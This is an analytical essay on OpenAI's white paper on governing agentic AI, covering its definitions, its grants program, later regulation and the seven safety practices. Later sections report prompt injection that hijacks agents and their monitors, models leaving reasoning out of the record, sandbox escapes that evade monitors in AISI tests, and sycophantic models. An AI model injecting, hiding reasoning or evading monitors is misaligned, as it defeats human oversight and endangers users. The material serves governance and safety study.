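# OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" and its definition of agenticness as a matter of degree

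## The white paper and the research grants that came with it

In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on AI systems that pursue goals for people with little supervision. They call this quality "agenticness" and treat it as a matter of degree. In their example, a user asks for help with baking a good chocolate cake that evening, and the system works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. They suggest seven practices for keeping highly agentic systems safe and accountable. OpenAI launched a program of research grants alongside the paper for outsiders to work on the questions it left open.

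Sixteen people at OpenAI wrote the paper, with Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage as lead authors. (The PDF lists Alex Beutel where OpenAI's web page for the paper lists Andrea Vallone.) Many of the sixteen came from the company's policy research team. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk posted on OpenAI's community forum in April 2024, Shavit likened the team to a think tank inside a larger organisation, concerned with how society as a whole should handle more capable AI. The authors worked for a company that would have to follow any rules based on their proposals. They seem aware of this difficulty, and write that AI developers neither can nor should settle these questions alone.

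Shavit and colleagues asked which practices could prevent the failures, vulnerabilities and abuses of agentic systems, and where each practice belongs in the making and use of an agent. In a failure, the agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way. A vulnerability lets an attacker co-opt or undermine the agent. In an abuse, a person uses the agent to do harm. Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on "baseline best practices", precautions that everyone expects of each party, so that after a harm people can identify who failed to take one. They offered their seven practices as building blocks for that agreement, and hoped they would help regulators, companies drafting contracts and insurance policies, and courts deciding how much care a party owed.

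### Language-model agents in 2023

A wave of experiments with language models prompted the work. A language model only produces text, but a programmer can turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop. The software gives the model a written goal, the model writes out some reasoning and names an action, and the software carries out that action. One available action is to start another agent with its own goal.

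Shavit's favourite example, from a Twitter post, was an agent with the goal of optimising its own code. The agent reasoned that, because it had a goal to accomplish, it should create a new agent, and it gave that agent the same prompt it had received. The second agent did the same, as did each one after it, and none ever worked on the code. In some science fiction, an AI with this goal improves itself repeatedly until nobody can stop it. Shavit called the agents' behaviour procrastination and took it as a sign that the systems of the time were bad at breaking a task into parts.

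In the paper, Shavit and colleagues similarly describe GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, as knowledgeable and clever in some ways but able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They expected that to change because developers were already adding web browsing, code execution and step-by-step written reasoning to their models. By October 2026, according to *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026), agents could take a research project from the initial idea to a complete draft of the manuscript.

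### The parties in an agent's life-cycle

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties so that people can agree on who should take which precaution. The model developer trains the AI model that powers the agent, and so broadly sets what the agent can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, which includes writing the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives in addition to the user's requests), connecting the model to tools and providing an interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals.

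The white paper's worked example is a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's Assistants API, which lets outside programmers build agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It also runs the model and connects it to tools such as a code execution environment, while a second company designs the app, chooses the system prompt and supplies an email template for the invitations, so the two companies share the role of system deployer. If the second company fine-tunes GPT-4 by training it further on its own data, it may also take on some of the model developer's responsibilities. The user is the customer who opens a session and states the scheduling requirements.

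So even a small product has two firms in one role and possibly two in another. Shavit and colleagues write that how firms sharing a role should divide its duties is an important question, but beyond the scope of the paper. That is a sizeable omission, since the question arises immediately in their own example.

The paper occasionally mentions two other parties. Third parties are the people and services an agent deals with on its user's behalf. The compute provider operates the chips and other infrastructure the agent runs on. It matters mainly in emergencies, and Shavit described it as the last line of defence when somebody has to shut an agent down. To do this, the provider would need to know that a harmful agent was running on its machines, and Shavit saw no easy way to give it that information without creating privacy risks.

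"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" presents this scheme as an aid to thinking and says that it does not settle who is responsible for what. A footnote gives the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility might fall on the user, who is a doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company as deployer.

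### What the authors disclaim

Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They commit to very little beyond that. They write that they "do not yet have strong recommendations on how accountability ought to be structured", and that they hope to start a public discussion without biasing it in any particular direction. Citing the paper as OpenAI's position on legal liability therefore reads too much into it.

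The seven practices also don't protect agents against hijacking, so a deployer could follow all of them and still run an agent that strangers can take over. The most common form of hijacking is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Shavit gave the example of a website altered to tell any visiting agent to send a million dollars to a given address. He and his co-authors expected hijacking to be a significant challenge and thought it would need new practices. They also warned that an injected instruction that takes over an agent could take over a second AI system assigned to watch it.

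A third omission is advice on how to train a model that reliably does what its user wants. The authors thought that training methods were changing too fast for anyone to codify, and that the science of predicting a model's behaviour from choices made in training was still at an early stage. A model developer therefore could not guarantee to deployers and users how a model would behave. This helps explain why most of the paper's proposals are precautions that people can take around a model whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

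"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls its seven practices insufficient for fully mitigating the risks of even 2023's AI systems, "let alone mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI". The practices were meant to work in layers, so that one might catch what another missed. The paper acknowledges that many were already in use in some form, and Shavit told the forum that experienced builders should find nothing surprising in them. On this account, the paper contributes more by trying to get everyone to expect these precautions of one another, and by frankly listing what nobody yet knew how to do, than through the precautions themselves.

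### The grants program

Shavit and colleagues end their discussion of each practice with open questions, 36 in total including one on training. The grants were meant to help answer some of them. OpenAI's call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), offered $10,000 to $100,000 per project, and possibly free use of OpenAI's models, ChatGPT subscriptions or other services. Projects were to last three to eight months. Applications were open from 14 December 2023 to 20 January 2024, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February, pending compliance checks.

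Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, non-profit organisations and independent researchers, and would not fund commercial products. It said it would judge proposals by their ability to produce actionable research, and it was most interested in work that could influence the development of agents soon, for example within the next 12 months. It would also look at each proposal's relevance and methods, the applicants' backgrounds and the fit with the company's mission.

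The areas of interest follow the paper closely. Seven are named after the seven practices, each with a few questions condensed from the paper's longer lists. Under human approval, for example, OpenAI asked when an action should require a person's explicit consent and how a designer could ensure that the person has enough context to give it. Under the legibility of agents' activity, it asked how to ensure that the reasoning an agent displays is faithful to the logic it used. An eighth area covers the indirect impacts of many agents in use across society, such as job losses, races to adopt agents before anyone has vetted them, over-reliance, shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders, and failures that affect many agents at once.

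Several of the paper's open questions concern how to divide responsibility, for example between a model developer and a deployer who uses the model in a way the developer never intended. OpenAI's summary includes no question of that kind, although the call for proposals mentioned accountability in general terms and allowed other proposals on the governance of agents. The omission is odd, because the paper was meant to encourage a wider debate on accountability.

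### Grantees and results

In the April 2024 talk, Shavit said that a colleague named Rosie, presumably co-author Rosie Campbell, had led the program. Shavit added that OpenAI had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants" and that the team looked forward to the results, but named no recipients and gave no total. A project that began in February 2024 and ran for the full eight months would have ended that October, so findings should have been available for about two years by now.

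Nine searches of the web and of research preprints found neither a public list of grantees nor a paper acknowledging one of these grants. The searches were not exhaustive, and individual acknowledgements may well exist. In June 2026, OpenAI's page for the paper had only a note that the program is closed, and the call for proposals carries the same notice.

The lack of a public record is more noticeable because a larger program announced at the same time has one. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI, together with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million fund for technical research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The agentic grants were a separate program, but Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, reported them as part of this fund and also wrongly described agentic systems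 as superintelligent. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's notice *OpenAI research grants* (2023) lists the two programs with separate terms. The Superalignment grants ranged from $100,000, the maximum for an agentic grant, to $2 million, and had a deadline of 18 February 2024.

Recipients of Superalignment grants are easy to find. One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges such a grant, and OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported many more in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The return lists 22 grants, of which 14, worth about $4.9 million together, are labelled "Superalignment Research Grant". None of the 22 labels mentions agents. Only four of the grants are between $10,000 and $100,000, and their stated purposes are an economic opportunity prize, small-scale farming, a tool for school districts and a "Foundation Day"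 grant.

The 22 entries add up exactly to the $7,610,333 that the nonprofit reported as its grants for the year, so no grants are unlisted. The nonprofit therefore very probably did not pay for the agentic program in 2024. This is only weak evidence about whether the program's grants were paid, because OpenAI's operating companies could have paid them, and the nonprofit's return would not include those payments.

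OpenAI has since disclosed more about another program. In August 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) named several winners of a later call for research on the economic and social effects of AI, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. OpenAI's announcement, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, gives the number of funded projects as 14.

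The only public information about the agentic grants is their terms and Shavit's brief remarks. These show that OpenAI was willing to pay for independent work on the weak points of its own proposals, but not how much it spent, whether the money reached all seven practices or only the fashionable ones, or whether any grantee reported unwelcome findings. Some of the later research on approving, monitoring and identifying agents may have begun with one of these grants, but without the grantees' names, nobody can credit the program with that research or fault it for producing nothing.

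## Agenticness as a matter of degree

Shavit and colleagues defined a system's agenticness as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". They made it a matter of degree because they saw no clear line between GPT-4 and agents, although they thought GPT-4 was very different from the AI agents in films, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which can do almost anything for their users. They divided agenticness into four components and expected AI to advance in each.

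Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than one that can only sort the questions into those two categories. Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which the system can achieve its goals. A setting is more complex if it spans several domains, involves many people with different interests, requires work over a long period or calls for several outside tools. A system that plays every board game expertly therefore has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess expertly.

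Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer service worker can handle a request that no customer has made before, but an automated service that follows fixed rules usually can't. Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. For example, a car with level 3 autonomy can drive itself in certain conditions, such as on a highway, while an ordinary car needs a person to drive it the whole time.

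Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from several other properties. A highly agentic system need not be conscious, deserve moral concern or choose its own goals, and they generally assume that people set the goals. It need not look or behave like a person, though people may think a humanlike system is more agentic than it is. It doesn't need a body, and many programs are more agentic than most robots, although independent action with physical consequences, as in a driverless car, can raise the risks. They also separate agenticness from how well a system performs a given task and how general its abilities are, though they say gains in either may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent.

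### The earlier list by Chan and colleagues

The white paper took its usage from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), who had treated agency as a matter of degree ten months earlier in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the idea to 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one.

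Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions about the distant future. In their example, someone using a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to write the queries, choose the papers and compile the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the subject.

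Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also distinguish it from autonomy. They consider many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

The two lists are the same length but overlap only partly. Independent execution is close to directness of impact, and the white paper treats long-term planning as part of environmental complexity. It leaves out goal-directedness because Shavit and colleagues assume that one can model an agentic system as having goals. It includes underspecification only in its opening description of agentic systems, and it adds adaptability.

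Another difference is that the white paper's definition measures what a system can *achieve*, whereas three of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics (all but underspecification) don't depend on whether it succeeds. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) describe a workshop in May 2024 where they asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. This unreliability makes the agent less agentic by the white paper's definition, but its directness of impact, one of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, is just as high as if it had got everything right. Anyone who wants to anticipate harm has good reason to prefer the older list here, since an agent that acts directly and badly is worse than one that only gives bad advice.

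### A self-driving car and a chatbot

Shavit and colleagues give no weights for their four components. Without weights, one system is clearly more agentic than another only if it scores at least as high on all four and higher on at least one. This is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, such as a level 3 car and the GPT-4 chatbot of 2023 without added tools.

| Component | Level 3 car | GPT-4 chatbot of 2023 | Higher |
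|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Drives safely along a suitable road | Answers questions on law, programming and much else | Chatbot |
| Environmental complexity | Real traffic with many other road users, but a single domain | Many domains, but only as text in a conversation | Unclear |
| Adaptability | Handles ordinary surprises, and needs the driver outside its set conditions | Attempts almost any request, with uneven results | Probably the chatbot |
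| Independent execution | Drives for long stretches without help | Stops after each reply and leaves any action to the user | Car |

The car scores higher on independent execution and the chatbot on goal complexity, so neither can outrank the other, however they compare on the remaining two components.

Adding up the scores would rank the two systems, but the ranking would depend on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the car scores 1, 2, 1 and 3 out of 3 on the four rows and the chatbot scores 3, 2, 2 and 1. With equal weights, the chatbot ranks higher, by 8 to 7. If independent execution counts twice, the car ranks higher, by 10 to 9. Such mixed results are not unusual. If the four components varied independently and never tied, one system would lead on all four in only one pair out of eight. The share is probably higher for real systems, because a stronger underlying model tends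 to raise several scores at once.

Choosing different components can also settle the comparison. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2025) grade systems on how they generate actions towards an objective, how they represent the link between actions and outcomes, and how they adapt when that link changes. They rate an autonomous car and a language model equally on generating actions and on adapting. They rate the car higher on representing outcomes because it models what steering and braking will do, while the language model has only learned which responses tend to go with which prompts. The car therefore ranks higher overall, but this scheme gives no credit for the range of goals, which is where the chatbot had its lead.

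The white paper's definition works best for comparing versions of one product. GPT-4 with a web browser and the ability to run code is more agentic than GPT-4 without them, because the additions raise some components of agenticness and lower none. Toner and colleagues also rank systems only within a domain. They rank game-playing systems from chess to Atari to the strategy game StarCraft II, and hacking systems from a chatbot that advises a person, to a system that wins a staged contest, to one that carries out a real intrusion. They never rank a game-playing system against a hacking system. Such comparisons are enough for the white paper's stated interest in what becomes relevant as agenticness increases, but a regulator could not use them to rank every AI product on the market.

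### Two tensions in the wording

Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from generality, yet their measure of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and their board-game system scores higher because it plays more games. Perhaps they meant that breadth counts only when a system can use it to pursue goals. But their example of a system that answers questions on programming and law fits this reading badly, since the system only answers questions. They also exclude performance from agenticness, even though independent execution depends on how reliably a system reaches its goals. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the first problem by grading generality separately from goal complexity, which seems cleaner.

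The phrase "limited direct supervision" is also ambiguous. It may refer to what a system *can* do without supervision, or to how much supervision it gets in use. Suppose the deployer of a capable purchasing agent requires a person to approve every order. If supervision is about ability, this requirement makes the agent safer but no less agentic. If it is about use, the deployer has made the agent less agentic by changing a setting. The word "can" in the definition and the car example both support the ability reading, while Chan and colleagues' directness of impact concerns use, since it depends on whether there is a human in the loop. Bent reports that one advocacy group treats authority as a separate measure. It has borrowed OpenAI's definition under the name "agenticity" and paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which a system is actually authorised to represent its user.

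"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" says in a footnote that people define agents in various ways for various purposes, and that many or all of its practices apply under many of those definitions. This is a good answer to disputes over definitions when it comes to the practices themselves, since a person should approve a large irreversible payment whether or not anyone calls the software an agent. It helps less with the paper's claims about what happens as agenticness rises, for example that fixed restrictions may become less effective. To act on such a claim, a deployer has to know which component of agenticness is rising and whether a given system has more of it than the last one.

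### Later definitions

During 2024 researchers mostly accepted the idea of a spectrum and adjusted the white paper's list of factors. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) noted that even a thermostat is an agent under the traditional definition, which covers any entity that perceives its environment and acts on it. They sorted the factors in existing definitions into environment and goals, user interface and supervision, and system design, but offered no new definition. The third cluster, system design, was not on the white paper's list. By this criterion, a system is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, or if a language model decides what the software does next.

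Their own experiments suggest, though, that an agent's design is an unreliable guide to its ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they compared elaborate agents with a simple method that calls GPT-4 again after a failed test, adding a little more randomness each time. The most accurate elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than the simple method, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much to run.

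Toner and colleagues, including Cullen O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the white paper, kept goal complexity and environmental complexity but merged adaptability with independent planning. They replaced independent execution with "direct action", meaning that the system acts on its environment itself instead of advising a person. This wording removes some of the ambiguity about supervision and makes the list more like Chan and colleagues' list.

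By 2025 some authors wanted a minimum threshold as well as levels. Bent argues that loose use of "agent" makes research hard to compare and may mislead policymakers. She requires an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings between interactions. She then grades systems that meet these conditions on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Miehling and colleagues likewise treat their three conditions as necessary and then grade how fully a system meets each one.

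A threshold answers the objection that a spectrum counts everything as agentic. Both schemes exclude thermostats, but they disagree about chatbots. Bent explicitly excludes basic chatbots, whereas Miehling and colleagues give a language model a grade on all three of their conditions. Shavit and colleagues could not find a dividing line in 2023, and these two schemes draw it in different places, so GPT-4 meets one threshold but not the other.

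Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, call OpenAI's definition useful but doubt that it describes what companies sell. They write that what the industry calls a multi-agent system is often a set of calls to language models, much like an ordinary program split into subroutines. They instead define agentic AI as a way of delivering software, in which an application carries out several connected steps inside a business. A deep-sea robot that finds its own way to unknown creatures would not qualify, however well it adapts. Their definition is persuasive as an account of the market, but it would be a poor basis for safety rules because it excludes the robot, which could score highly on every component of agenticness.

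*Defining AI Agents*, a compendium published in September 2026, collects metrics and benchmarks for the same five dimensions that Bent uses. Better measurement of each dimension would settle many arguments about individual scores, but it would not determine how much autonomy makes up for a lack of adaptability.

### Degree or category in law

A legislator can write a rule that becomes stricter as systems become more agentic, or one that covers only a category of "agents". The argument for treating agenticness as a matter of degree is that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, so any cutoff will be arbitrary and developers can design products to fall just below it. A graded rule can also adjust duties to the system, so that lighter duties could reasonably apply to an agent that must get a signature for each payment than to one that pays on its own. The argument for a category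 is that people need to know before they act whether a rule applies to them. A company cannot comply with "take more care with more agentic systems" if nobody can say whether its product is more agentic than a rival's.

The usual compromise is to set thresholds on a graded scale, as the law does with blood alcohol limits for drivers. But agenticness, unlike blood alcohol, has no unit of measurement, and a badly placed threshold does harm. *Mind The Gap* (2026) discusses a scale of levels on which regulators might reserve the term "agentic AI" for levels 4 and 5. This would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already use tools and carry out multi-step plans. A threshold on one observable feature, such as the ability to make payments without approval, looks more workable than one on agenticness as a whole.

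The case for regulating by degree also depends on whether risk follows agenticness. In his April 2024 talk, Shavit said that the problems he was describing "increase in proportion" to how agentic a system is. Consider a ten-line program that pays every invoice arriving in a company's inbox. It scores close to the bottom on goals, environments and adaptability, yet one forged invoice or misplaced decimal point could empty the account. Now take a highly capable agent on a sealed computer with no accounts, no network and no tools that reach outside. It can do little direct harm, unless somebody acts on its bad advice or it breaks out. (The white paper warns that current methods of isolation may not hold very capable agents.)

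So the claim is false if taken literally. Access and reversibility matter at least as much as agenticness. Greater reliability increases independent execution but should reduce accidents. A weaker, more plausible claim is that among systems with the same access, those that plan more of their own actions are harder to predict and so need closer monitoring. Shavit was speaking informally and may have meant only this.

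### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems as a category but treats their autonomy as a matter of degree. Article 3 defines an AI system as, among other things, one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, this means some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low minimum. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, so a 2023 chatbot easily meets the autonomy requirement. Adaptiveness, which in the Act means learning after release, is optional.

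Once a system has the minimum autonomy the Act requires, having more doesn't affect whether the Act applies. Under the non-binding guidelines, though, the level of autonomy is an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight and other precautions. The invoice program probably falls outside the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. That exclusion is defensible in a law about AI, but it shows that the Act's scope depends little on how large a loss a system could cause.

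The Act has no category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to regulate systems by function, and reads "varying levels" of autonomy in the Act's definition of an AI system as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones. In *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported a warning from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions do cover agents, but calls the Commission's regulatory thinking preliminary. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. That status brings further duties, so a difference of degree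 can change a model's legal obligations.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has gone further by addressing agents by name. Its digital ministry announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework devoted to the subject. The current text, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is and lists common features, such as some degree of independent planning over several steps. Because the framework is guidance, the exact boundary of the category matters little.

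IMDA separates two things that the white paper's definition combines. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, given its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to act, given its instructions and the level of human involvement. A software agent that can read any file but change none has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. One that can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at each step, has a larger action-space and little autonomy. Autonomy here depends on how the agent is used, with four levels of human involvement ranging from a person who approves every action to one who only observes.

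The framework treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Autonomy and task complexity affect how likely something is to go wrong. Access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and their reversibility affect how bad the result would be. This approach accounts for both the invoice program and the sealed agent better than a single scale does, even though the framework concentrates on agents built on generative AI.

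In one of its case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, set thresholds for an agent that handles internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as corrections to links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Because Dayos set its thresholds by type of task, it did not have to decide how agentic the agent was overall.

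## The seven practices and how they have held up

Dayos applied two of the white paper's seven practices when it sorted IT requests by risk. It judged which tasks suited its agent and required approval for some of the rest. The other five practices are setting an agent's default behaviour, making its work visible, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to a person, and being able to shut it down.

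### Evaluating suitability for the task

The system deployer or the user should check that an agent can do the intended task reliably in the conditions it will face. Shavit and colleagues consider this harder than testing a chatbot, because an agent may have to get a long series of actions right. If a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 95 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, so an agent that checks its own work could do much better.

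A deployer can test an agent on each part of its job separately. One early deployer, building an agent on GPT-4 to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many parts to test, the deployer can start with risky ones, such as payments. But an agent that passes every separate test may still fail to chain the steps together. Nor can any set of tests cover all the rare events of the real world, a problem that also delayed self-driving cars. Shavit and colleagues knew of few better methods than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to actual use. They also wanted developers and deployers to test how much harm a system could enable, for example by assisting in cyberattacks.

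Few companies publish the results of such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025, with 45 fields of information for each. It drew on public sources and correspondence with the companies, and involved no experiments. No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17 per cent), or for 135 of the 240 fields related to safety (56 per cent). Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Companies may test more than they publish, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. Still, a customer judging whether an agent suits a task usually has little information to use.

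Organisations' own reports to the OECD's voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies are somewhat more encouraging. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections, which is the kind of assessment the white paper recommends.

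### Limiting actions and requiring approval

Some actions, such as a large, irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. For these, the deployer should require the user's authorisation first. The deployer can also forbid some actions outright, or have the agent "time out" periodically until a person reviews its work and lets it continue.

Users asked to approve an agent's actions may not understand the requests, or may face so many that they approve them without thinking. Shavit and colleagues mention minimum review times but don't recommend them. Prohibitions can fail because an agent that may not take an action itself could email somebody and persuade them to take it. The white paper proposes letting agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and running the most capable ones in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

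OpenAI has since built much of this into ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a feature called Watch Mode pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI also restricted the agent's network access and, at launch, switched off its memory so that attackers could not use prompt injection to extract data from it.

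In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91 per cent of the actions that called for it, a figure the company considers an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. These are good results for the most serious actions, but they don't measure whether users read the requests. Watch Mode partly addresses rubber-stamping by keeping the user present, though a user who is present can still click "yes" without thinking. Singapore's framework for agents also warns of this tendency, which it calls automation bias. PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies* explains the term as too much trust in systems that have worked well.

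Approval also seems to be common outside the AI companies. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes an OECD study based on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many let agents work alone only up to set points, where a person must review or approve the next step. According to a Korean summary of the study, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), organisations commonly require approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deletions. The researchers approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed to talk were Japanese. Organisations with careless practices were probably less likely to take part, so approval may be less common than the interviews suggest.

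### Setting default behaviours

This practice falls mainly to the model developer, who can train a model to behave sensibly when its instructions don't cover a situation. Someone who wants help with a cake won't list all their preferences, so the agent needs background assumptions, for instance that users would rather it didn't spend their money. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent should lean towards the least disruptive way of reaching its goal and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. They note that too many questions make an agent tiresome and can intrude on privacy. Understanding the user better doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since some models use what they infer about a person's beliefs to tell them what they want to hear.

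ChatGPT agent's confirmations belong here as well as under approval, because OpenAI trained the model to ask for them. The safeguard therefore depends on how reliably the model asks. Trained behaviour of this kind can vary between systems. In another OpenAI test, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, refused 98 per cent when it ran on the model o3. A payment system that requires a signature would still block an unsigned payment if the agent failed to ask, though the agent might find a way around it.

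### Making activity legible

The deployer should show the user what an agent is doing and why, so that the user can spot errors and step in. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of the agent's actions, which can cover more of the work than requiring approval can because it slows the agent less. They add that actions a person reviews only afterwards should be easier to reverse. The deployer can also show the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

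Even in 2023, "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" warned against relying fully on the reasoning an agent displays. Research had found that models sometimes reach their conclusions by other means. Agents were also starting to write thousands of words per action, more than a user could follow. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards does not help, because it is likely to make up a plausible account.

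The first of these problems has grown. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report on its tests of new models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can leave more of it out of the record.

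AISI also told models to omit particular content from their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this uninstructed in ordinary use. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

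For now, records remain very useful. Rein (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. Rein recommends that companies protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system. The white paper treats legibility mostly as a matter of presenting information to a user, and says little about an agent that might alter the information first.

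### Automatic monitoring

Since no user can read everything an agent writes, the deployer or the user can set up a second AI system to check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. If the monitor is the same model as the agent and reads all of its output, computing costs may double, and they rise further if the monitor also writes out its reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss what a larger one is doing, though it may still do well enough because recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly. Shavit and colleagues feared that competition on price would push deployers to monitor as little as possible. They also worried about privacy and about authoritarian governments using monitoring to control people.

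If a prompt injection hijacks the monitor along with the agent, nobody is alerted to the attack. This is most likely when the two models have had similar training. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so an agent and its monitor may often come from the same family.

Monitoring has worked in practice. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But AISI's results suggest that monitoring is getting harder. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions without access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent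 for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32 per cent.

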